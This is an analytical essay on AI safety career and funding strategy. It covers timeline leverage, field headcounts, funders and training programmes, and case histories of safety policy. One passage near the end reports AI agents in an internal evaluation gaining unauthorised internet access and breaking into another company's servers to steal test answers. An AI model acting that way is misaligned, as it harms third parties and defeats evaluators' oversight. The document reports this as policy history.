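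The first row has the clearest derivation. For 2027, Taylor gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and China a 10% chance. Taylor put the risk of extreme concentration at 22% if the United States gained that advantage and about 50% if China did. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. Taylor calls the numbers in the other three rows "illegible guesses" made after thinking about the considerations.

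The note gives the product of Taylor's 2045 factors as 0.14, but they multiply to 0.157. Correcting this makes the 2035 future about 1.75 times as valuable as the 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times. Without rounding, MacAskill's ratio rises slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. Both Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates still rank 2035 first.

### How much more risk early work must remove

Because success is worth more in the 2035 world, work aimed at 2027 has to remove more risk to be equally valuable. The note puts the extra at 29% by Taylor's estimates and 54% by MacAskill's (31% and 56% unrounded). If you could lower the probability of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world, work aimed at 2027 would be more valuable only if it lowered the probability in that world by more than about 1.3 points by Taylor's estimates, or 1.55 by MacAskill's. This comparison leaves out how likely each world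 is.

The rule counts percentage points, so it is easier to satisfy than it may sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of takeover is 40% in the 2027 world and 20% in the 2035 world, and that your work would remove a twentieth of the risk in either. You would remove 2 points in the 2027 world and 1 in the 2035 world, which is enough to satisfy the rule by either author's estimates.

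The odds then come back in. If early work removes twice as many points, Taylor's estimates give it a leverage ratio of 2 ÷ 1.31, or about 1.5. At Kokotajlo's roughly even odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029, the early case wins by the same 1.5. At Erdil's 20%, the ratio is about 0.4 and the late case wins easily. (This crudely treats every later date as 2035.)

Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well could plausibly meet the condition, and should focus on shorter timelines. They give funders different advice because, if AI research is automated by 2027, the shortage will probably be of capable people, and it is hard to see how tens of billions of dollars could do much good before new organisations have time to start up and train staff. With more time, funders can expand gradually. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for many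 human-level AI researchers that remain under control. This argument is weaker if money can already buy useful research done by AI, because funders then don't need to wait for a slow takeoff.

The early case has also changed in the eleven months since the note came out. The end of 2027 was almost two years away then and is about one year away now. Kokotajlo has raised his odds of automation by the end of 2027, which strengthens the case for focusing on that scenario, but only people already in position can still do much about it. A newcomer whose work takes two years to have an effect would be too late to influence it.

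The 29% and 54% seem to deserve very little weight, because they depend heavily on one row of estimates. Swapping each author's 2027 and 2035 guesses about good enough values makes the products for the two years almost equal (0.240 and 0.241 for Taylor, 0.053 and 0.056 for MacAskill). The authors say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They initially expected the longest timelines to have the most valuable futures, but changed their minds largely because China is more likely to lead later.

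Taylor and MacAskill's agreement on 2035 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Taylor's estimate declines from 2035 to 2045 mostly due to failures of reflection, while MacAskill's declines mostly because fewer people with good values hold power. The authors consider the general point, that the value of avoiding takeover varies with the date, more important than the numbers, which seems right.

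For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on longer timelines, such as 2045. They expect a lower risk of takeover by then, because more people will have worked on preventing it and takeoff will be slower, so improvements to the future are less likely to be wasted. They are unsure whether people will be better or worse placed to make those improvements then than now. A later community would understand the problems better, but it might have fewer contacts at the leading AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies run them.

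That last doubt could reverse the recommendation. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% on a short timeline and 90% on a long one. The better odds would make trajectory work about 29% more valuable on the long timeline, but losing a little over a fifth of the community's influence would cancel that gain.

Growth in the field makes the comparison even harder. The forum version of the note, Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, draws on the growth of effective altruism, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money. The movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and its committed funds by about 24% a year, excluding FTX money. A community growing at 10–25% a year would be two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other funders would probably expand their efforts too, and a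 larger community accomplishes less per person if the best opportunities are already taken.

### Weighing years by the decisions people make in them

Taylor and MacAskill tie all their estimates to the date when AI research is automated. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and spreading the answer over many years. This gives each year a weight instead of setting a start and an end for the critical period.

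The post's example is a choice between starting an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and taking a two-year master's degree in public policy first. The degree makes the student 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference. A student who expects transformative AI at the end of 2033, and plans around that single date, gets either seven years of ordinary work or five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is the same total.

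The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supplied the weights for a better calculation. He put 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These weights fall later than his forecasts for AI's abilities, since people will go on making important decisions after AI research is automated. Leaving out the years after 2036, which are the same either way, the comparison is:

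job now = 15 + 25 + 20 = 60

degree first = 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

The degree comes out slightly ahead. The post then adjusts for leverage, citing Greenblatt's arguments that early scenarios are more neglected and easier to plan for. It multiplies the importance of the years before 2029 by 3 and the importance of the years after 2036 by 1/3. The final column below shows the results with weaker multipliers.

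| Period | Importance | Share with multipliers 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | Share with multipliers 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

With the original multipliers, the job is worth 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90, against 63 for the degree, so the advice changes to taking the job. The two options tie when the early multiplier is only 1.2, and at 1.5 the job wins by 67.5 to 63. The overall distribution of effort is therefore much more sensitive to the multipliers than this decision is.

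The advice depends more on how long the degree stays useful. If the 40% boost never wore off, the years after 2036 would count too. The job would still score higher with the original multipliers, by 103 to 82, but the degree would score higher with the weaker ones, by 100 to 94. The advice also depends on how many of the important decisions before 2029 have already been made. If a third have been made by January 2027, the early multiplier must exceed 1.8 for the job to score higher.

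The evidence for the multipliers is thin. The post adapts them, crudely by its own description, from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. According to the post, the multipliers could be totally wrong, but the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones. The survey is now two years old, and neglectedness may have changed since. There is also some risk of double counting, because someone judging the "importance" of a period may already be considering how much people can influence it.

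Even so, the example doesn't show that everyone should avoid slow preparation. tlevin, who is on leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back, considers a degree a fairly flexible form of preparation that is very useful if AI doesn't arrive early. Research aimed at distant AI is riskier, since the researcher has to guess what the technology and the world will look like.

### The case for slow projects

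Ord's example of a book seems to support the opposite conclusion. The book has a one in five chance of coming too late, which reduces its expected value by only a fifth. In the same essay for Forethought, he concludes that the community is probably underrating work that takes five or more years to produce benefits.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from leverage, meaning how much more good the same work does if AI arrives early. Suppose a quick project does good whenever AI arrives, and a slow one does good only if AI takes more than five years, which Ord gives an 80% chance. If the quick project does equal good in both cases, the slow project has to be 1.25 times as good in the late case to match it (1 ÷ 0.8). If the quick project does three times as much good in the early case as in the late one, its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the slow project has to be 1.75 times as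 good in the late case (1.4 ÷ 0.8). Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so plenty of slow projects would still meet the higher threshold.

Ord offers two encouraging examples. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord himself hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AI would come too soon, and he still meets people who work on these risks because they read it. Ord picked both successes with hindsight, and both projects started when most forecasts put AI much further away than they do now. The examples show that people can be too quick to abandon slow work, but they don't show how often slow work succeeds.

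One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of the Forethought essay disputed Ord's view that professionals already hedge strongly against early AI. The commenter argued that many researchers work on problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if AI came soon, and that too few people try to slow AI development. If that is right, the community could be doing too little for both early and late scenarios, because work that looks urgent is not necessarily a good hedge.

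Todd made the largest published claim for slow investment in an April 2025 discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025). He wrote that people could get roughly ten times more leverage by investing in career capital or by building organisations and movements, and that this could easily make up for the chance of being too late. If all years count equally and the investment does multiply your effect by ten, it is worth making unless the chance of being late exceeds 90%. If it only doubles your effect, the limit is 50%.

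Todd gave no evidence for the tenfold figure in the discussion. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, part of a career guide he wrote, output typically rises two to five times as people advance along a career path, and most people take around 20 years to reach peak productivity. Switching to a much more useful career can multiply a person's effect further, and an organisation's founder can claim some credit for the work of its staff. A tenfold increase is therefore possible, but too high as a default for a few years of study.

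Smaller investments of time can produce a net gain much sooner. In the guide's example, someone with a five-year horizon spends one year becoming 30% more productive for the other four. That gives 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. The gain is small, though, and if work in the first year counts double, starting straight away is better because it gives 6 years' worth instead of 5.2.

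Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, objected to separating preparation from impact at all. She had seen people rule out a doctorate as if a student could achieve nothing before graduating, though she had organised students herself while at Harvard. She had also seen people drop projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were often worse even over the same period. She advised people to choose work that is useful on any timeline and to stop revising the forecasts.

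tlevin replied with questions that still depend on timelines, such as whether the current US administration will make the key choices and whether graduate school would keep someone away from the work for too long. Elmore is right that counting only the peak undervalues slow projects. But few kinds of work are equally valuable on every timeline, and the master's example shows that the years spent preparing can matter most.

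### Personal fit

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines personal fit as roughly your chance of excelling in a particular job. Personal fit can outweigh fairly large differences in leverage. If early work has three times the leverage of late work but you would be four times as good at the late work, the late work has higher expected value when the early and late scenarios are equally likely.

A first-year university student has published a calculation that includes aptitude in the estimates. The student compared rushing into technical research with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps do some field-building. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of impact.

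| Path | Short timeline | Medium timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Rush into research | 5 | 2 |
| Invest first | 0 | 50 |

At even odds, rushing is worth 3.5 and investing 25. If p is the probability of a short timeline, the two paths tie when:

5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

This gives p = 48/53, so the student should invest unless a short timeline is more than about 91% likely.

The result depends almost entirely on the 50, which makes investing 25 times as productive as rushing on a medium timeline. If investing were only five times as productive, the top of the range in the 80,000 Hours guide, the 50 would become 10 and the tipping point would fall to about 62%. The same odds would also lead to different advice for an experienced machine-learning engineer. If the engineer could achieve ten times as much as the student by starting now (50 and 20 units) and gained nothing extra from further study,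 the tipping point would be below 38%.

This is why Delaney, like Todd, thinks people in frontier AI companies and key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Todd suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak instead of exactly when AGI will arrive. He thinks all but the most extreme short timelines still leave people time to invest in themselves.

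Personal fit is hard to know in advance. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that someone who places a high value on having a direct personal impact can rationally attempt a career change that will probably fail. But a community that encourages a hundred such attempts also has to count the useful work the unsuccessful candidates would have done elsewhere.

### From leverage to a portfolio

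If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumed, with the value of an extra unit of work roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, the shares in the decision-importance table can serve as a rough budget. With the original multipliers, 44% of effort should go to influencing decisions before 2029, compared with 24% under the weaker multipliers and 15% with no adjustment for leverage. All three leave more than half of the effort for later decisions, though some of that work has to start now. These figures are illustrative and rest on one person's weights, so the range matters more than any one of them.

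The budget doesn't translate directly into technical work, policy work and field-building, because each has early and late versions:

- **Technical work.** Forethought rates detailed plans that use techniques available now as most valuable on short timelines. Foundational research can take years to pay off and needs a longer one.
- **Policy work.** Delaney thinks governance work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and US government work on nearly all of them. Work in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and long ones. So does backing candidates for state or junior national office, who need time to rise.
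- **Field-building.** Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Recruiting experienced people who can start contributing within months is better suited to the early case.

Policy work may gain the most from an early start, because policy careers tend to peak late. The 80,000 Hours guide puts peak output at around age 30 in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, while first-term US presidents average 55, and a person's odds of reaching Congress are over four times higher in their sixties than in their thirties. But much useful policy work doesn't require seniority. The guide describes a nurse, Rashida Polk, who joined a technology-policy fellowship and within two years was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. It also warns that experienced people often think they need another degree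 before entering policy when several months of targeted reading and networking would be enough, so they rarely face the choice in the master's example.

The estimates don't clearly show which way the community's current portfolio should move. Ord suspects professionals may be betting too heavily on early AI, whereas tlevin isn't sure the field is far from the leverage-weighted allocation, but both views are impressions. Delaney suggests working out how much of the community's effort currently goes to each timeline, which would first require knowing how many people do each kind of work.

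## Counts and surveys of the people doing the work

Anyone who wants to change how the field divides its people and money first needs to know the current division. *Field Building Analysis*, a web page that compiles other people's figures, gives totals of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The later figure comes from a September 2025 list of AI safety organisations. Its compiler found the organisations through Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The list includes 68 active technical organisations with about 620 people, and 45 non-technical ones, mostly in policy research, government and advocacy, with 489.

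### Who is in the count

The list has no category for field-building. It counts MATS, the Berkeley research hub Constellation and its London counterpart LISA as technical, with 48 people between them, and the funder Open Philanthropy as non-technical, with 15. It also counts Apart Research twice and omits 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Moving the first four organisations to field-building and removing the duplicate gives roughly 560 people in technical work, 470 in policy work and 60 in field-building, but the last figure is certainly too low because of the omissions.

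People at the listed organisations have found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, against 10 on the list. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks of transformative AI. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups, and academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety. It includes 135 people at the British, European and American government bodies for AI, but no legislative staff.

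The list's largest gap may be at the AI companies. The list includes 105 people in total at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and gives its tally as about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. Using that figure would raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400. But the tally comes without a definition of a safety role, so it may include content moderators as well as people who study whether models deceive their users.

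Growth rates are even less certain. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of technical workers on the list grew by about 21% a year. Growth in non-technical workers was closer to linear, but faster from 2023. The increase from 100 non-technical workers in the 2022 count to 489 in 2025 probably overstates the growth, because 294 of the 489 work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations have grown, and the earlier count probably missed others.

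If the whole field grew by 20–40% in the following year, a similar count in late 2026 would come to between 1,300 and 1,550 people. Some organisations plan to grow much faster. MATS wants to double in size by filling more than 40 posts in a year, according to its job advertisement for a *Recruiting Lead*. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) mentions a nonprofit that plans to go from about 40 staff to 80, and estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their workforces five- to tenfold since 2023. Three years of 21% growth would not quite double the number of technical safety workers, so these workers have probably become a smaller share of everyone working on advanced AI.

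### Money is growing faster than staff

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what each of the main funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Its staff figures are full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
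| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | 11 |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | 140 |

By these totals, giving will more than triple in a year, which is probably an overestimate. Coefficient Giving's billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is for a programme that also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people, and by November the foundation had not published a list of grants. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. But even without the OpenAI Foundation, and with only half of Coefficient Giving's billion, the total nearly doubles.

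The forecasts for individual funders are rough. An earlier 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, only 86% of that fund's 2025 grant money went to AI. The table also omits what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

No funder's figures split neatly into the three kinds of work. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Bergal reports that Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million that year. If all of that falls within the $351 million, field-building received about 43% of the money, far more than its share of the headcount. Field-building grants pay for stipends, courses, events and office space, so they fund fewer permanent staff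 per dollar.

### What employers say they lack

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical work. They described plenty of talented junior applicants and too few senior researchers to mentor them. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality falls, so organisations hire people who can work independently from the start. They also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they know, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision.

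MATS had asked similar questions in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which drew on 31 interviews and sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments within an existing research programme, "connectors" start new programmes, and "amplifiers" manage and communicate. In 2024 the large AI companies wanted experienced iterators, while growing organisations of 10 to 30 people gave priority to amplifiers as well. In Teichman's interviews iterators were still the most wanted, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

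80,000 Hours surveyed a broader group in 2025. Leaders of top organisations had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). One to three years of policy experience was usually enough. According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, this survey and one by a grantmaker both found senior management and operations posts the hardest to fill. Todd gave a similar list in his May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026): operations, communications and policy.

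These samples are small, and the respondents know one another. In 2023, organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. Many of those who publish the results also run training programmes, give career advice or make field-building grants. They have good access to employers but also a stake in finding a shortage of workers.

Employers also report vacancies, which show what they want at the salary they offer, and this may differ from what would do the most good. A survey of AI safety organisations won't include a congressional office that has never considered hiring an AI specialist, or an organisation that nobody has founded. When a post has 20 suitable applicants, the person hired adds only the difference between their work and what the next best applicant would have done, whereas someone who is the only suitable applicant adds everything the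 post achieves.

Reports disagree about whether employers usually find few qualified applicants or many. Some employers receive hundreds of applications for a non-research post and find at most five people who meet the basic requirements. But one hiring manager quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. The article draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

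The organisations have some reason for caution. One found that people with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But most of the candidates in the article were still trying to get in, so it probably gives more weight to their frustrations than a random sample would. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 forum discussion, includes a sharper complaint that organisations with money and hundreds of applicants lack management if they can't absorb more staff, and that funders should pay for middle managers and training.

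### What training programmes achieve

About 20 research fellowships, some of them in policy research, expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. About seven programmes for other roles, such as the Horizon fellowship in US policy and Talos in EU policy, train about 300. Many of the research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. A tally across several technical and policy programmes is also near 80%, though its compiler gave several reasons to distrust it. *Field Building Analysis* puts the share of BlueDot's 2022 cohort in full-time AI safety work at 37%. A short course that admits more beginners can be expected to place a smaller share of its participants, but it could still change more careers per dollar.

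The high placement rates can't be typical of every programme. If the field grows by 20–40% a year from 1,100 people and replaces the tenth who leave (an assumed figure), it takes in 330 to 550 new people a year. But if 80% of 2,000 fellows found jobs in it, they alone would number 1,600. Many fellows must therefore attend more than one programme, take jobs the count misses, already work in the field, or never join it.

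Cost estimates show a similar gap. *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost of a career change at $5,000 to $40,000. Dividing Coefficient Giving's $150 million by 330 to 550 new workers gives roughly $270,000 to $450,000 each. That calculation overstates the cost per new worker, because the money also supports existing workers, people who will join later, and some projects outside AI. But the lower figures seem too low to be the full cost of adding a worker, and they come from a compilation rather than from the programmes' accounts.

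The time from entry to a first job can be short. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Todd thinks people can move into policy, communications or operations in a couple of months. But the length depends heavily on what counts as entry. Marius Hobbhahn developed the plan for Apollo Research, the testing organisation he now runs, within months of joining the MATS programme in early 2023. That was about eight years after he was handed a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015.

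The programmes may not have caused all of this. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for their four most important career influences, 60% named, unprompted, a programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Only 2% named MATS, which was then quite new.

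This is better evidence than a few success stories, but it probably overstates the effect. Some respondents came through the field-building organisations, and the funder of those organisations ran the survey. Bergal acknowledges both problems. The survey also can't show what respondents would have done otherwise, and it leaves out people who attended the same groups and went into something else.

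Selective programmes have the same difficulty, since a fellowship that takes the best 3% of applicants chooses people who might have found jobs anyway. If 80% of fellows end up in the field and 60% (an invented figure) of similar rejected applicants do too, the programme has added 20 workers per hundred places, not 80. The fairest test would compare people who just got in with people who just missed. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, so luck probably decides many cases near the line, which would make the two groups fairly alike.

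Even that comparison is flawed, because fellows and rejected applicants compete for the same jobs. If a programme helps its fellows take posts that rejected applicants would otherwise have filled, it will appear to add workers when it has only changed who fills the posts. If rejected applicants instead join a different fellowship and succeed, the first programme will look useless, even though both fellowships may have helped their participants.

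### How many workers one field-builder adds

These figures give a rough estimate of the multiplier. The funders in the table have 140 staff, and MATS, Constellation and LISA had 48. If including the missing organisations brings the total to between 200 and 400 field-builders, and 330 to 550 people enter the field each year, there are between 0.8 and 2.75 new workers per field-builder each year.

The share that field-building caused is a judgement. Crediting it with a tenth of the lowest figure gives about 0.1 added workers a year. A third of a middle figure gives 0.5, and three-quarters of the highest gives about 2. If recruits start work after a year and a tenth of them leave each year, then after T years:

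added workers = yearly rate × (1 − 0.9^(T − 1)) ÷ 0.1

| Yearly rate | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 12.3 |

The twentyfold range reflects the uncertainty in the evidence. A field-builder also gives up direct work, so field-building comes out ahead only once their recruits have done more years of work than they would have done themselves. Assuming equal ability, this happens in the fourth year at the highest rate and in the eighth at the middle rate. At the lowest rate, the recruits have done less than three years' work after ten years. The middle estimate therefore favours direct work for someone who expects the critical period to end within five years, and field-building for someone who expects it to last ten.

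The table leaves out recruits who recruit others, and including them would raise the later figures. It also uses averages for the whole field, but a person choosing a job needs to know what one more field-builder would add. That could be much less than the average if the field can't absorb the recruits. Suppose ten senior researchers can each mentor three people. Doubling the number of applicants might improve the quality of the thirty who get places, but it wouldn't create more places. An organiser who frees the senior researchers from administration, so that each can mentor a fourth person, adds ten places without recruiting anyone.

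Teichman's interviewees suggested ways to use scarce mentors better. Mentors could write structured evaluations of their fellows' judgement, speed and independence, which would make hiring less risky for employers. Four-week work trials would let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates, but would produce less research. Some large organisations could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because internal rules limited headcount.

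Money is less of a limit than it was, but someone has to decide where it goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) argues that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year that would otherwise go unspent. The post is a recruitment pitch for those jobs, and the $30 million doesn't measure the benefit of a hire, since colleagues might have made the best of those grants anyway. Coefficient Giving is also short of projects to fund. In September 2026 it invited founders to propose new organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

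### Which people are scarcest

The argument that policy people are scarcest rests on Barnes's survey and on how hard they are to replace. Teichman's interviewees met many technically strong candidates who didn't understand how a bill becomes law or which agency regulates what. People learn much of this only by working in government, and some posts also require citizenship or a security clearance, so a surplus of applicants in London does little to fill vacancies in Washington. However, Teichman did fewer interviews about policy than about technical work, and the headcounts don't show policy falling behind. Policy work has nearly as many people as technical work and may have grown faster since 2022.

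The best evidence of a shortage in technical work is that fast-growing companies have few safety staff. Employers also still want good experimentalists. But thousands of people are already training for these jobs, and most fellowships reject nearly all applicants. Technical teams instead lack people who can choose a research direction and supervise others, and another entry-level course won't produce such people quickly. Putting a safety method into a commercial model also takes software skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, so AI companies tend to fill jobs doing this work from their own engineering staff.

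The case for managers and organisers has the most support. Employers in two surveys ranked these jobs highest, there are few training places for them, and budgets are growing faster than staff. A shortage of managers and organisers would also explain how organisations can have hundreds of applicants and still have unfilled posts. The main doubt is whether there are too few such people or employers are unwilling to hire them. 80,000 Hours defends employers who insist on knowledge of AI safety, on the grounds that a chief operating officer needs it for strategic decisions, such as how to budget if AI might arrive soon. But experienced managers outside the field have few ways to demonstrate that knowledge, and some organisations have responded by promoting junior staff instead.

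Moving researchers into these jobs is not an easy solution. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the technical group Redwood Research, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of the people now joining technical and policy organisations could found or help lead a field-building one. He said those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Greenblatt also thinks field-building is underrated, but wants researchers to continue their research while spending more time on it. Because the field is short of mentors, senior researchers may be more useful doing both than moving to field-building full time.

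## Case histories of how long work took to have an effect

The estimates of what a field-builder adds assume that recruits begin useful work after a year. An AI company or a government may then take years to act on that work, and the next government may undo the result. Seven histories from the past decade show how much these delays vary. Two are about technical work, four are about policy, and one is about the growth of AI governance as a field.

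### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good behaviour. This normally requires a formula for how good the behaviour is, which nobody can write for many tasks. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people compare pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, and trained it towards the behaviour those people preferred (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). The system learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. Some new behaviours took about an hour of a person's time.

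"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, so the companies most likely to use its method already knew about it. Even so, the method took four and a half years to reach a widely used product. OpenAI began trying it on language models in 2019, and in January 2022 made models trained this way the default for its business customers. ChatGPT followed that November. Much of the delay was because no language model in 2017 could hold a useful conversation. Chatbot companies still train on human preferences, alongside newer methods.

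### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several other organisations, proposed that developers use such tests when deciding whether to train or release a model. Four months later, Anthropic published a company policy built around this idea. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage AI risks, according to *Our First Year*, an account by Ilott and Leung, two leaders of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

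The four-month figure depends partly on the start date chosen. An outside team had already tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Some of the people who wrote the proposal also worked at the companies that adopted it, and were partly describing what their employers were about to do.

Legal duties took longer. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law in January 2026. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and California requires less. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, developers must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks (those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but the law sets no standard for the assessment. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, described it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments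 into legal ones.

### An order that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about three months after his administration secured voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Its most forceful provision used the Defense Production Act to make companies share safety test results for their most powerful models. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring the reports.

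Public alarm helped bring about Biden's executive order on AI safety. ChatGPT was less than a year old when he signed it, and Elon Musk had called for a moratorium on advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) adds that, according to his deputy chief of staff, Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue machine.

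President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. This immediately halted the order's safety and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days later, Trump told agencies to review the work they had done under the order, according to FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work*.

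Some of the work survived. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that agencies had already written their reports, so the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. The US AI Safety Institute, which the order had prompted, also stayed open, and the new administration later renamed it. Givens was right about the reports, but the duty to share test results ended before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, and it would have become more valuable as models grew more dangerous. Little is publicly known about how the sharing worked, so it is hard to say how much the government lost.

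The US government moved quickly again in 2026. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, the Treasury secretary convened the heads of the largest banks, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* An executive order on AI security then gave major roles to the Treasury, which had not previously led on AI policy. A later president could revoke that order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

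### California's second attempt

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to determine whether their most powerful models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

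Wiener built their advice into another bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill still included annual audits in July 2025, starting after a delay to let the auditing industry grow. The final law requires neither audits nor a kill switch. Technology industry lobbying weakened it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

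SB 53's first big test came in summer 2026. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, a swarm of AI agents gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. A state official said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local quotes a former OpenAI employee's rough estimate that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

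Both had reason to think well of the bill, and neither can show that an auditor would have caught the agents in time. But later events support the estimate of two years. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Newsom ordered agencies in September 2026 to recommend what to do about independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. These measures were much like those he had vetoed two years earlier.

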